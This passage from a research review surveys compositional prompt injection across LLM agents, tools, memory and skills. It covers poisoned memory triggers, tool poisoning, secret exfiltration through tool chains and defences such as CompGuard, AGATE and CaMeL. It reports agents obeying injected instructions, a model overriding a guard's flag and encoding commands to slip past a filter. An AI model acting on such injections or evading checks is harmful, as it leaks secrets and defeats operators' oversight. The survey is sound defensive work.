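*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) describes an attack that enters through one robot and spreads to others in messages. The newer GPT-5.1 scored a perfect 100 for resisting attacks in its own prompt, compared with 91.2 for GPT-4o. But it was only somewhat better at stopping the spread, scoring 0.62 for spreading the malicious influence, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 also scored 0.77 for obeying that influence.

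Under one protocol, the study also compared unsafe actions that the attacker triggered directly with those that a robot triggered by forwarding a message. Forwarded messages accounted for a large share, and long chains were more common than with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison shows how the harm spread through the group, but not whether a robot obeys a peer more readily than it obeys the attacker.

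*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that moving an attack from single agents to a multi-agent system increased the risk and reversed some of the safety trends seen in single agents. A company that chooses a model based on single-agent tests could therefore choose a poor one for a chain of agents. The result is not universal. In one four-agent experiment, described in a later section, a forged approval relayed between agents led to no unsafe action.

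*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a much larger sample of attacks on single agents, from a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far below those in Triedman and colleagues' study, but the gap doesn't measure the danger of adding agents, because the competition used newer models and counted every attempt, including early experiments by people still looking for an approach. It also required attacks to leave no trace in the agent's final reply to the user.

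### Instructions that wait in memory

Memory can carry an instruction between components even in an application with only one model, because the session that stores the text and the session that reads it may be weeks apart. *MemoryDojo* (2026) writes the process as

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's request in session t, M_{t−1} is the memory left after the previous session, ρ is the retrieval method, and c_t is what the agent recalls. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned web page in session 3. If the system stores part of the page, the agent can recall an instruction from it in session 8, when the page is no longer in its context. For the attack to work, the system has to store the instruction, retrieve it at a useful moment, and act on it.

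*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of 1,700 cases on ChatGPT, Claude, Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mixtral. The attacks included encoded instructions that took effect only after a trigger, false user roles in memory, poisoned documents in a search database and malicious tools that imitated legitimate ones. Up to 49% of cases succeeded on the weakest systems, while ChatGPT blocked about 85%. The overall rates combine these attacks, so they don't measure memory attacks alone. In a separate demonstration on the platform Poe, an instruction stored in one session triggered an invoice approval in another.

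Storing the text is harder in practice than in some experiments. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that real memory systems select and rewrite what they keep, while earlier studies treated storage as direct. Rewriting can break an attack that depends on an exact phrase, but it may do little against a plain request, such as the refund in the kettle email. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about the user, which later sessions could then recall. Defences written into the prompt worked inconsistently across models.

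Some systems load the stored memory every time instead of retrieving it selectively. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two agents and found that stored instructions could influence a later session in both, with no further action by the attacker. One of them, Hermes, copies its memory into the system prompt when a session starts, so a sentence from a stranger's document can end up where the developer's rules normally go. In systems that select memories, the attacker can write the instruction to match a common task. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a poisoned memory that stays inactive until the user makes a request resembling the one it targets, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting.

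These experiments don't show whether waiting makes an instruction more effective. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) could test this with its 896 matched pairs of attacks. Both attacks in a pair have the same goal, document and environment, but one acts immediately and the other waits for a later user request. Both also get the same second turn in which to succeed, so the immediate version isn't at a disadvantage. Studies of relayed instructions need similar pairs that differ only in whether the instruction is relayed.

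Attacks are harder to catch when they wait. An iXBT article, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти*, reports a study in the journal IEEE Access of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents that keep information between sessions. The attacks fell into four families: chains of poisoned entries, rewritten policies, hidden triggers and slow drift. Attacks by hidden trigger or slow drift could look harmless for almost the whole task and cause damage only in the last few interactions, so checks on individual prompts missed them. The article also describes a test by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which injected text altered an Amazon Bedrock agent's session summaries and so reached later sessions.

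Ordinary files can have the same effect as memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that spread between separately operated assistants when people ask them to read and write shared documents. The assistants never message each other and share no memory. This goes beyond compositional injection as defined earlier, because the assistants belong to different applications. However, the boundary of an application would not stop the injected text.

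### The same chains without an attacker

Text from one component can mislead another even without an attacker. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) to answer questions about company accounts. After the researcher extracted the figures, Singh and Pawar altered 346 of them across 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. The later agents had no access to the source documents.

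The false figures became harder to recognise as the agents used them. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the true figures, flagged 72.0% of the false ones in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewed report. By then the analyst had calculated growth rates from them and the writer had supplied business reasons for the growth. Some figures probably also dropped out of the text, which may explain part of the decline. In a separate run without checks, only 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report.

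Singh and Pawar then tested where to place an automatic check against the source figures. When the check ran only at the end, 58.4% of the false figures survived, compared with 16.2% when it ran after every agent. Most of the benefit came from the first handoff, where the check caught 75.4%. They conclude that timing matters more than the tool, but their design exaggerates the difference. The final check could detect errors but not correct them, while the earlier checks passed corrections to the next agent. A fairer comparison would let the final check send a report back for revision.

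The study also tested the practice of multiplying each hop's separate probability. Multiplying the shares of errors that escaped each check predicts that 10.6% would survive all the checks, well below the measured 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to reformatted numbers that the checks failed to match.

Unlike an injected instruction, a false figure isn't designed to spread and doesn't tell the next agent to do anything. But the refund agent in the kettle example has the same weakness as Singh and Pawar's reviewer, which could check the report only for consistency.

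Interference can also occur inside a single prompt. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, studied an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that scores how well a candidate's CV fits a job, using instructions from several text files. They ran 144 trials on 12 job descriptions, with the original prompt and three edited versions:

- an added 200-line module about evaluating recipes, which had no detectable effect
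- an irrelevant job category in the shared rules, which raised the average score from 2.72 to 2.89 on a five-point scale
- changes to headings and layout, which had no detectable effect

The added category had a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d of 0.63), but none of the agent's recommendations changed. The effect is less surprising than it sounds because Lin and Liu chose the CV score as their main measure for its direct dependence on the table of categories they had edited. The experiment used one model and one application, and all the text was in the same prompt, so it involved no hop. It suggests that separate headings don't keep one set of instructions from affecting another, which matters when a developer pastes another model's output under its own heading.

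### Why success rates do not show prevalence

The number of real compositional injections depends on how many applications connect a component that reads outside text to one with permissions useful to an attacker, how often attackers target those applications, and how often the attacks succeed. These experiments measure only the success rate, often under conditions that favour the attacker. Lupinacci and colleagues placed the entire malicious prompt in one passage of a document to make retrieval more likely, and used system prompts with little security guidance. Triedman and colleagues chose frameworks that could run code and mostly kept the default settings. According to the iXBT article, the 2,614 simulated attacks don't show how common such attacks are.

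Real attackers may succeed less often than the researchers because they don't know how an application is built, or more often because they can adjust an attack until it works. Counting user complaints wouldn't show how often attacks succeed. In Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, users usually received a correct answer to their question while the malware ran, so they had no reason to report anything.

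## Experiments on chains of tools

An agent can carry an attacker's text between tools as well as between models. In conventional software, one program calls another in code that a reviewer can read. An agent's tools, however, are often linked only by the agent's actions. The agent runs one tool, reads or stores the result, and runs another several turns later.

### How text gets from one tool to another

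Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, studied agents that edit files and run commands for programmers. They describe three places where one tool can leave text for the next:

- the model's context, where a tool's result stays available and the model can copy it into a later call
- shared files, as when one tool writes a report to a temporary folder and another opens it
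- environment variables, which are named settings, such as an access key, that the operating system passes to the programs it starts

Text passed between tools is harder to monitor in files and environment variables than in the context, because it may never appear in a tool call. The second tool's arguments might contain only a file name.

Tool descriptions are a fourth route, and the model reads them before any tool runs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, explains that an attacker can hide instructions in a description where human reviewers don't see them. These can make the model prefer the attacker's tool or put harmful values in its tool calls. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits the company Invariant Labs with naming such attacks "tool poisoning". It also cites MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases on 45 real MCP servers. The 20 agent set-ups in that benchmark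 generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit.

### Instructions in tool descriptions and results

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, attacked six commercial and open-source coding agents through a tool the attacker controlled. The user asked only for a maze game. The tool's description contained an instruction to call the tool before doing anything else, and its result contained an instruction to download and run a program. The attacker had no access to the agent's built-in command tool, so the attack depended on the agent calling it.

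The attack succeeded in about 73% of attempts on older releases, averaged over 25 combinations of agent and model. When Xie and colleagues put the same content in the description alone, it succeeded in about 10% on average. They suggest that models treat descriptions as documentation and a tool's result as guidance for their next step. Repetition may also have helped, because the result restated claims from the description.

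Tests of newer releases help to separate the agent's design from the model's resistance. This table shows how often the attack succeeded with the same two models before and after each agent's update:

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4, old → new release | Claude Sonnet 4.5, old → new release |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 100% → 10% | 100% → 20% |
| Claude Code | 60% → 0% | 70% → 0% |
| Windsurf | 60% → 50% | 90% → 100% |
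| Cline | 100% → 90% | 100% → 100% |

Cursor and Claude Code had stopped putting full tool descriptions in the prompt, which probably explains most of their improvement. The model also matters. On the new release of Cline, the attack never worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 but always worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each rate comes from at most ten attempts, so small differences mean little.

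In one attack on the older Claude Code, a separate guard model was given the command without the surrounding story and correctly flagged it as an injection. The main model received this verdict as advice, dismissed it as a false alarm and ran the command. Some of the CrewAI runs described earlier failed similarly, when an agent identified the danger but nothing forced the rest of the system to stop.

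### When an ordinary interpreter runs the model's output

An interpreter is a program that executes text as code, such as a database engine, a command shell or a web browser. If an application passes a model's output to an interpreter, a plain-language instruction can lead to a conventional attack. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model usually doesn't create the weakness in these cases, but gives the attacker a way to influence a program that treats the model's output as trusted.

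They describe documented cases with several interpreters:

- **Database:** A chatbot answers questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language, and its account can read every table. An outsider asks in ordinary words for the table of users, the model writes a valid query, and the database runs it.
- **Browser:** In a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat page, a prompt made the model decode some text into web code. The page displayed the answer without neutralising the code, so the browser ran it and could read the user's login token.
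- **Shell:** An MCP server for managing Amazon cloud services built its command lines unsafely. Such servers often run on a developer's own machine, where an outsider can't reach them, but a poisoned file in a code repository could make the developer's assistant add a second command to a legitimate one.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) explains that the two stages differ because a conventional interpreter executes input based on its syntax, while a model acts on its meaning. A filter that searches incoming messages for SQL may therefore find nothing, because the SQL doesn't exist until the model writes it.

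The hop from model to interpreter is easier to secure than a hop between two models. A web page can display the model's answer as plain text, and a command tool can pass each argument separately so that the shell can't run it as a new command. Parameterised queries help when the developer writes the query and the model supplies only the values. If the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed command to protect, so the developer has to limit the database account's permissions instead. None of these measures stops the model from choosing a permitted action with harmful values, such as a refund to the wrong account.

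Some of these cases hardly involve injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian include a shop's chatbot that gave customers' addresses to anyone who supplied an order number. The shop's software never checked whether the person asking owned the order, so the request didn't have to override any instruction.

Another experiment used a concert assistant with one tool, which could fetch any web address. An administrative service on the same machine accepted only local requests, so the assistant could use it but outsiders couldn't. Four attacks came through the chat, and a fifth hid an instruction in a concert review that the application would later retrieve for another user's question. Susceptibility varied substantially across seven models. The tool deliberately had no address checks, so the test measured the models' resistance and not how common the flaw is.

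### A configuration auditor and a webhook notifier

The chains in Shah and Kathrotia's study work without a flawed interpreter or a malicious tool. Their main example uses two ordinary programming tools. A configuration auditor with no network access reads settings files, including one that holds passwords and keys, and writes a report to a temporary folder. A webhook notifier, which has no permission to open the settings files, reads a summary from a file and posts it to a web address.

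An agent receives a work order to audit the configuration and post the summary. The auditing tool copies the secret keys into its report, and the notification tool sends the report out. Each tool stays within its permissions, but the notification tool has sent keys it could not have read itself.

In another chain in the study, which doesn't steal data, a logging tool records an error about a failed security certificate, and a tool that edits settings responds by turning off certificate checks. As in the refund chain, the first tool's output affects what the second one does, but the error message needn't contain an instruction.

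The benchmark has 560 tasks, 360 of them attacks and 200 legitimate. Based on the 354 attack runs that finished, unprotected agents completed 72.9% of the attacks with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 79.4% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 84.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Shah and Kathrotia call this a scaling law, in which more capable models are more vulnerable. Three models from one family are weak evidence for a law, and a better agent also completes more multi-step tasks of every kind. In Xie and colleagues' tests, some newer models resisted attacks that had worked on their predecessors.

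The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash can be separated by how the attack began:

| How the attack began | Does it need an injected instruction? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, apparently routine work orders | No | 223 of 280 (79.6%) |
| Instructions hidden in a file, a proposed code change or an error log | Yes | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |
| A change that stays inactive until a later automated build | No | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |
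| A goal that one agent splits into subtasks for another | No | 15 of 20 (75.0%) |

The rows add up to 265 successes in 360 tasks, but the paper's total for this model is 258 in 354. Leaving out six unfinished runs can't remove seven successes, so at least one figure is wrong. The error is too small to affect the main findings.

Only 30 of the 360 attacks clearly depend on an injected instruction. The 95% confidence interval for their success rate is wide, about 44% to 80%. In most of the others, the agent carried out its work order. An attacker could still have written the order, since the study allows for tickets that an outsider writes and a developer pastes into the agent. The model then receives the attacker's words as the user's own request, so an injection filter has little basis for flagging them.

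Success rates in the core tasks varied widely by type of harm. They were between 94.3% and 100% for six of the eight types, including stealing credentials and weakening encryption settings. They fell to 57.1% for injecting shell commands, where agents made quoting errors, and to 5.7% for setting up a hidden network tunnel, which took more steps than most runs completed.

In the tasks that split a goal between two agents, neither agent refused. Gemini 3.8 Flash working alone refused 15.4% of direct high-risk requests, but those requests were also worded differently, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting the work removed the refusals. The success rate on the split tasks was 75.0%, slightly below the rate for the core tasks.

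### Why the scanners found nothing

Five scanners examined each of the 32 tools separately and flagged none. They included two programs that search code for known security flaws and a review by language models. Shah and Kathrotia present the result as a detection rate of 0%, but the tools contained nothing malicious to detect. The same 32 tools did all the legitimate programming tasks in the benchmark, so flagging them would have been a false alarm. The result fits the earlier argument about testing components separately, but it is weak evidence of how well the scanners detect a malicious tool.

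Scanners do better when a single tool contains the attack. In Xie and colleagues' study, two scanners that inspect tool descriptions and calls caught the poisoned tool on all six agents, though the researchers had not tried to disguise it.

Studies of skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, give a more realistic picture of what scanners miss. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined 1,520 skills from the public marketplace ClawHub, of which 651 passed individual inspection. The 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and an automatic check flagged 22.25% of these as potentially dangerous. A human audit judged only about 18% of the flagged findings to be real risks. That still leaves about 14,000 risks, but because about four in five findings are false alarms, the check would be hard to use for blocking unsafe combinations.

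*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) compared skills run alone and together. Harmful flows from one capability to another were close to zero for single skills, while attacks on combined skills succeeded more than 33% of the time. In a second comparison, where agents confused one authorisation with another, risky approvals rose less, from 15.7% to 27.0%. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) searched 4,000 public skills and found that harmless, unmodified ones could already combine to produce malicious behaviour. These studies show that dangerous combinations exist in public collections, but not how often users install them together.

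### Injected instructions that use several skills

In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of skills, using an injected instruction in every attack. In one case, an agent checking a software release searched the web and found text asking it to compile the deployment settings into an audit report and send it to an outside team. One skill read the settings, which included database passwords. A second formatted them, and a third emailed the report. The injected text named no skill, so the agent worked out the chain itself.

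The tests covered 76 job roles and five kinds of attack. When the attacker didn't know which skills the user had installed, the overall attack success rate ranged from 12.1% to 45.8%, depending on the model and the agent platform. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on both platforms.

On one model and platform, average attack success rose from 35.2% with two skills in the chain to 55.4% with three, then fell to 21.8% with six. The hop arithmetic described earlier predicts the decline in longer chains, but not the initial rise. Liu and colleagues think a middle step makes the transfer look like routine work, because the agent sends a formatted report instead of raw passwords. If so, adding a step to tidy up data could make an attack more likely to succeed.

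They also let three skill scanners remove anything they flagged. The share of tests in which the agent assembled a complete chain fell from 63.2% to between 31.6% and 40.8%. The scanners prevented chains by removing some of the skills they needed, even though no scanner could see the whole path. The strictest scanner reduced the agents' score on legitimate work from 0.69 to 0.60.

### CompGuard

Shah and Kathrotia's defence, CompGuard, controls what each tool can do while it runs. Every tool declares in advance which files, web addresses and environment variables it needs. When the agent calls a tool, CompGuard gives that tool alone access to them and withdraws the access when it finishes. It also shuts down the tool's processes, so none are left running for the next tool to use.

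Withdrawing permissions wouldn't stop the auditor from leaving secrets in a file, so CompGuard also tracks data. It labels passwords, keys and other values that look secret, and keeps the label on copies in other files. Before anything leaves the machine, CompGuard checks that the user asked for an external report, the address is on the tool's list, and the message contains no labelled data. The notifier's message fails the last check.

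The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits on files and network connections, so they still apply when a program disguises a command to get past a text filter. When Shah and Kathrotia used only a text filter, shell-command attacks succeeded in 19 of 30 tasks, compared with 17 of the same 30 without any defence. The model responded to the filter's error messages by encoding its commands. The two extra successes could be chance, but the filter clearly didn't help with these attacks. It worked much better against changes to the scripts that run when a programmer saves code, cutting their success rate from 97.1% to 3.1%.

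CompGuard stopped every attack that reached a forbidden operation, although two had small effects before it stopped them. In one, 18 bytes of a planted secret reached a test listener on the same machine, and in the other a command changed a settings file in the project folder.

The running cost was low:

| Measure | Without CompGuard | With CompGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate programming tasks solved | 91 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
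| Tasks that ran out of turns | 9 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked | None | 2 of 100 |
| Added time per tool call | None | About 61 microseconds, plus 1.8 milliseconds to start a process |

Agents solved more tasks with CompGuard because its limits interrupted edits and loops that would have used up their turns. Both false alarms came from certificates that looked like secrets. Labelling whole files instead of individual values would have raised the false alarm rate to 10%. In a separate test on cloud faults, CompGuard blocked none of 615 legitimate calls.

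Setting up CompGuard is the larger burden. Someone has to write an accurate declaration for each tool, and the current version runs only on Linux. CompGuard also still gives each file in an unusual format a single label for all its contents. The same two people designed both the attacks and the defence, and they report no test in which an attacker studied CompGuard and adapted to it. Its perfect score on their own attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

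CompGuard's data labels also mark whether data is secret, not whether it is trustworthy. In the refund example, the call to the payment tool contains no secret and the tool is allowed to make payments, so these labels would not lead CompGuard to block the call. Other runtime policies, covered in the next section, restrict the order in which an agent may use its tools.

### When the request comes from an insider

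A chain of tools can cause harm even if nobody outside the organisation wrote any of its input. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested requests from employees with ordinary access in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a study from a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A coordinating model split each request into three subtasks, typically to retrieve data, process it and distribute the result. In one scenario, each step of a plan to share customer figures looked routine, but together the steps published personal data outside the company without the required approval.

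Ten of 14 requests, or 71%, led to plans that broke company policy even though every subtask passed review. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 92%. Prompted models simulated the agents, so the study measured plans, not damage in a working system.

The individual steps were less harmless than the headline result suggests. Subtasks were screened with only two safety classifiers. A third classifier flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, though it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones. When Ahad and colleagues asked a language model to reason through the 14 plans, it found in each one a step that was a violation by itself. Better review of single steps might therefore have caught some of the plans.

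The paper reports that its own defence, which checks the whole plan before any agent starts work, detected all ten attacks when combined with data-tracking rules. This result was guaranteed, because a scenario counted as an attack only if the plan checker had flagged it. More usefully, the checker also cleared all eight harmless plans.

This study is at the edge of this report's subject because the insider's request is a compositional attack but contains no injected instruction that a filter could remove. The same is true of most of Shah and Kathrotia's tasks and of the studies that count dangerous pairs of skills. These studies show that an agent's combined permissions can be dangerous no matter who gives the instructions.

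The evidence about injection itself comes mainly from Xie and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and the 30 injection tasks in Shah and Kathrotia's benchmark. Agents in all three studies followed injected text across several tools, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the agent's design. None of the studies tested the same instruction on an agent that could do the whole job with one tool, so they don't show whether spreading an attack over several tools makes an agent more likely to follow the injected instruction.

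## Experiments on stopping an injection between components

A check between two components can examine the text that passes between them or the action that follows. A check on the text has to recognise an attack, which an attacker can reword. Checking the action doesn't depend on the wording, but someone has to decide in advance which actions to allow. Both kinds of check can block legitimate work, so experiments need to measure how often they do so as well as how many attacks they stop.

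### Authorisation after a failed review

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested whether a system can prevent an unsafe action after its reviewing agent has failed. Their pipeline has four agents. A supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task to the other three in turn: a researcher retrieves documents, a validator approves or rejects the task, and an executor acts on a database of 1,000 email records. The team ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with three random seeds and one model, Gemma 4.

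They used two measures of failure:

- The unsafe action rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the executor carries out.
- The judgment bypass rate is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack gets past the validator's review.

The two rates differ when something after the validator prevents the action.

In the first attack, the team replaced the validator with a routine that forged an approval for every task without calling the model, so the judgment bypass rate was 100% by construction. The executor carried out every unsafe task when there were no further checks, but none when two authorisation checks ran before it, even though the validator was still compromised.

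One check requires the validator's approval to include a token signed with a secret key. The token is valid for one task and one use. The other check is a policy oracle, a program that looks up the proposed action in a separate list of allowed actions.

To find out which check stopped the unsafe actions, Safin and colleagues tested each one alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The token made no difference, because the attacker could sign the forged approvals. The policy oracle stopped every unsafe action. This comparison used one seed. Tokens may still help against an attacker without the key, who would have to forge a signature, but the team didn't test that case.

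The policy oracle had an advantage in the main experiment because its rules copied the labels used to score the tasks. Safin and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy that did not use the labels and instead listed which actions are allowed on which resources. This policy also stopped every unsafe action and agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, although the same group wrote the tasks and both policies.

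The second policy receives only the action and the resources involved, so the perfect agreement shows that those two facts were enough to separate safe from unsafe in this test. They wouldn't be enough for the kettle refund. The refund agent is supposed to pay refunds, and this one is wrong only because of its amount, its destination and the person who asked for it.

### A forged approval that caused a different problem

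The second attack left the validator intact. It was a compositional injection because the researcher component retrieved a document with a forged approval, a confidence score and a false claim about the document's origin, and the validator received the researcher's summary without being told where it came from.

No unsafe action followed, even without the authorisation checks. The validator treated the forged approval as suspicious, but it also rejected about half of the legitimate tasks.

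| Attack | Checks in place | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | Token and policy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a summary | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a summary | Token and policy | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a summary | Token, policy and filter | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

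The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% is probably due to chance, since the token and policy can't make the validator approve more tasks. The rates also varied widely between seeds.

The filter in the last row is another call to the same model, placed between the researcher and the validator. It removes claims that somebody has already reviewed or approved the task. It caught 97.2% of the forged approvals and removed nothing from clean documents. The share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49.1% (53 of 108 runs) to 7.4% (8 of 108).

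With the filter in place, however, the validator approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, up from none. Safin and colleagues think it had been rejecting tasks indiscriminately when it saw the forged approval, and made a few ordinary mistakes once the filter removed that claim. The policy check stopped all three tasks. Without the authorisation checks, the executor would have carried them out, so a filter that makes a pipeline more useful can also make the later check more important.

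The forged approval was conspicuous, and a subtler one might have fooled both the filter and the validator. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) concerns these subtler injections, which imitate the surrounding subject matter. A conspicuous forgery is also useful to an attacker who only wants disruption, because a few planted documents could stop much of the pipeline's legitimate work.

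### Who approved the action, and where the data came from

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks both facts missing from a simple list of permitted actions. The gate is part of the software that runs an agent's tool calls, and it uses no language model to make its decisions.

The authorisation check looks for a grant in a ledger. Only the operator's settings or a real approval event in the host software can create a grant, so text in a document claiming approval has no effect. An approval covers one exact set of arguments, so the agent needs a new one if it changes the recipient. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Operators can also issue grants in advance, with limits on the amount per call and in total.

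The data check records fragments of the files, web pages and tool results that the agent reads. When a tool call would send text across a protected boundary, the gate compares that text with the fragments. In one example, maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value into an internet address record. The value is actually a server password, and whoever controls the address can read it. The agent may be allowed both to read the value and to write the record, so only the value's origin shows the problem.

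One of AGATE's scenarios resembles the kettle case. An agent has to process two refunds if it has standing authorisation and otherwise ask for confirmation. An attacker's memory file states that the user has approved such refunds indefinitely. When the operator had allowed no tools, the gate denied the refund call because it had no grant. When the operator had instead allowed the refund tool broadly, that satisfied the authorisation check and left only the data check. A shop that wants automatic refunds would be in the second position unless it issued narrower grants.

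The data check failed in another scenario, which involved deleting a mailbox. The gate denied a call that contained copied text, but the agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later call to the simulated deletion tool went through. Text matching can't track information through a paraphrase or translation, and an LLM paraphrases at most hops. AGATE is designed to decode common encodings before comparing text, but the reported tests don't establish that this feature was active.

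The gate also issued at least one denial in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five came from legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two came from files that shared a name, and one was a correct application of the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the tasks failed as a result.

AGATE's largest figure is a collection of 153 attack-chain records. Most describe how agents behaved without the gate, and some describe refusals, so the total doesn't measure how many attacks AGATE stops. The records do indicate why recognising hostile wording is a weak defence. Agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs and refused in 24 when scenarios presented it openly, but carried it out in 23 of 52 runs and refused in 9 when routine wording concealed it. The two sets used different scenarios and scoring methods, so wording may not explain the whole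 difference.

The experiment closest to a test of blocking used 12 business scenarios. On a platform where AGATE could only record its findings, the agent made the targeted call at least once in all 12. On a platform where AGATE could block calls, the agent made the targeted call in 2, and in one of those the call was a legitimate message. But only the first platform received the instruction that brought the scenario's content into the agent's context, which could explain much of the difference.

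### Rules for combinations of tools

AGATE judges each call as it happens. A system can also reject a dangerous combination before the agent starts. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, propose this approach at Microsoft. Every tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data is, whether it can send data out, and which parts of the network it may use. The system combines the policies of all the tools in a session by taking the strictest value of each. If tool i handles data of sensitivity Cᵢ and may run in network zones Zᵢ, the session gets

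C = max(C₁, …, Cₙ) and Z = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ

The second formula means that the session may use only the zones that every tool permits. Adding a tool can therefore tighten the rules but never loosen them. The system rejects any session that combines confidential data with a tool that sends data outside.

The system has to check all the tools together, because a set can fail even when every pair passes. Suppose one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three, so the system has to reject the set.

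Schneider and colleagues applied the rules to every pair and triple of 16 policies, which cover 32 tools:

| Rule for mixing sensitivity levels | Pairs rejected | Triples rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Mixed levels allowed, but sensitive data must stay inside | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These percentages count combinations in a catalogue. The study didn't run attacks against a live agent or measure task completion, so a high rejection rate could mean good protection or an unusable system. For example, the catalogue's email policy is incompatible with all 15 others, so an agent under these rules couldn't read the company wiki and send an email in the same session.

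The study argues that the default has little downside because tools at the same sensitivity level can almost always work together. Whether that holds depends on how often real tasks stay at one level. The study also suggests dividing a blocked task into shorter chains, which would preserve the protection only if files passed between the chains kept their labels.

The first stage ignores the order of the tools, so it treats reading a secret and then posting a message the same as doing them in reverse. A second stage tracks the order while the agent works. In one example, an agent reads salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The session's sensitivity level has risen by then, so the system blocks the upload and ends the session. Schneider and colleagues give three such examples for this stage but no measured success rate.

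Like CompGuard's labels, these track secrecy and not trustworthiness, so they wouldn't stop the £900 refund.

### A planner that doesn't read and a reader that can't act

Separation designs try to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed the design described earlier, in which a privileged model calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

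This prevents an email from adding a step to the plan, but not from changing a value within it. Willison later explained the flaw using the example of a request to send Bob a document he had asked for in a meeting. The quarantined model finds Bob's address in the meeting notes. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there.

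Researchers at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL, which Willison expands as "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program.
2. A special interpreter runs the program, and the quarantined model processes any untrusted text along the way.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it.
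4. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a policy for that tool.

In Bob's case, the policy could refuse to send a private document to an address that came from an untrusted source. This only works if someone has written a suitable policy for the tool. According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the original system stopped nearly all injections in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks.

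SPA, the plan-first system by Girrens and Wang described earlier, applies a stricter version of the same idea. Its planner runs only once per request and receives no results, errors or reasons for a rejection, because repeated attempts could let an attacker's text influence the plan. For later requests, the planner sees a description of each stored result but not its contents.

Girrens and Wang also tested the plan-first approach without the information-flow checks, and only 4 of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, all in the banking tasks. Adding the checks stopped those four but caused the drop in completed tasks given earlier, because about half of all runs now ended in a rejected plan. That is a large loss for stopping four attacks, although the test probably understates the benefit. The benchmark's standard attack is mainly designed to redirect the agent, while the checks also protect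 against false values such as an attacker's account number.

Stored results were a smaller problem than expected in the same tests. Letting the planner read their contents raised attack success only from 0.3% to 0.6%, and it raised task completion from 62.5% to 65.9%. Girrens and Wang caution that the attack wasn't designed to wait in memory, so this comparison is weak evidence about an attacker who plans for a later session.

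Also hiding the installed tools' descriptions from the planner, to protect against poisoned ones, made the system nearly unusable. Without the information-flow checks, it completed only 14.1% of AgentDojo tasks, mainly because it often couldn't match the hypothetical tools in its plan to those available.

### When separately protected agents work together

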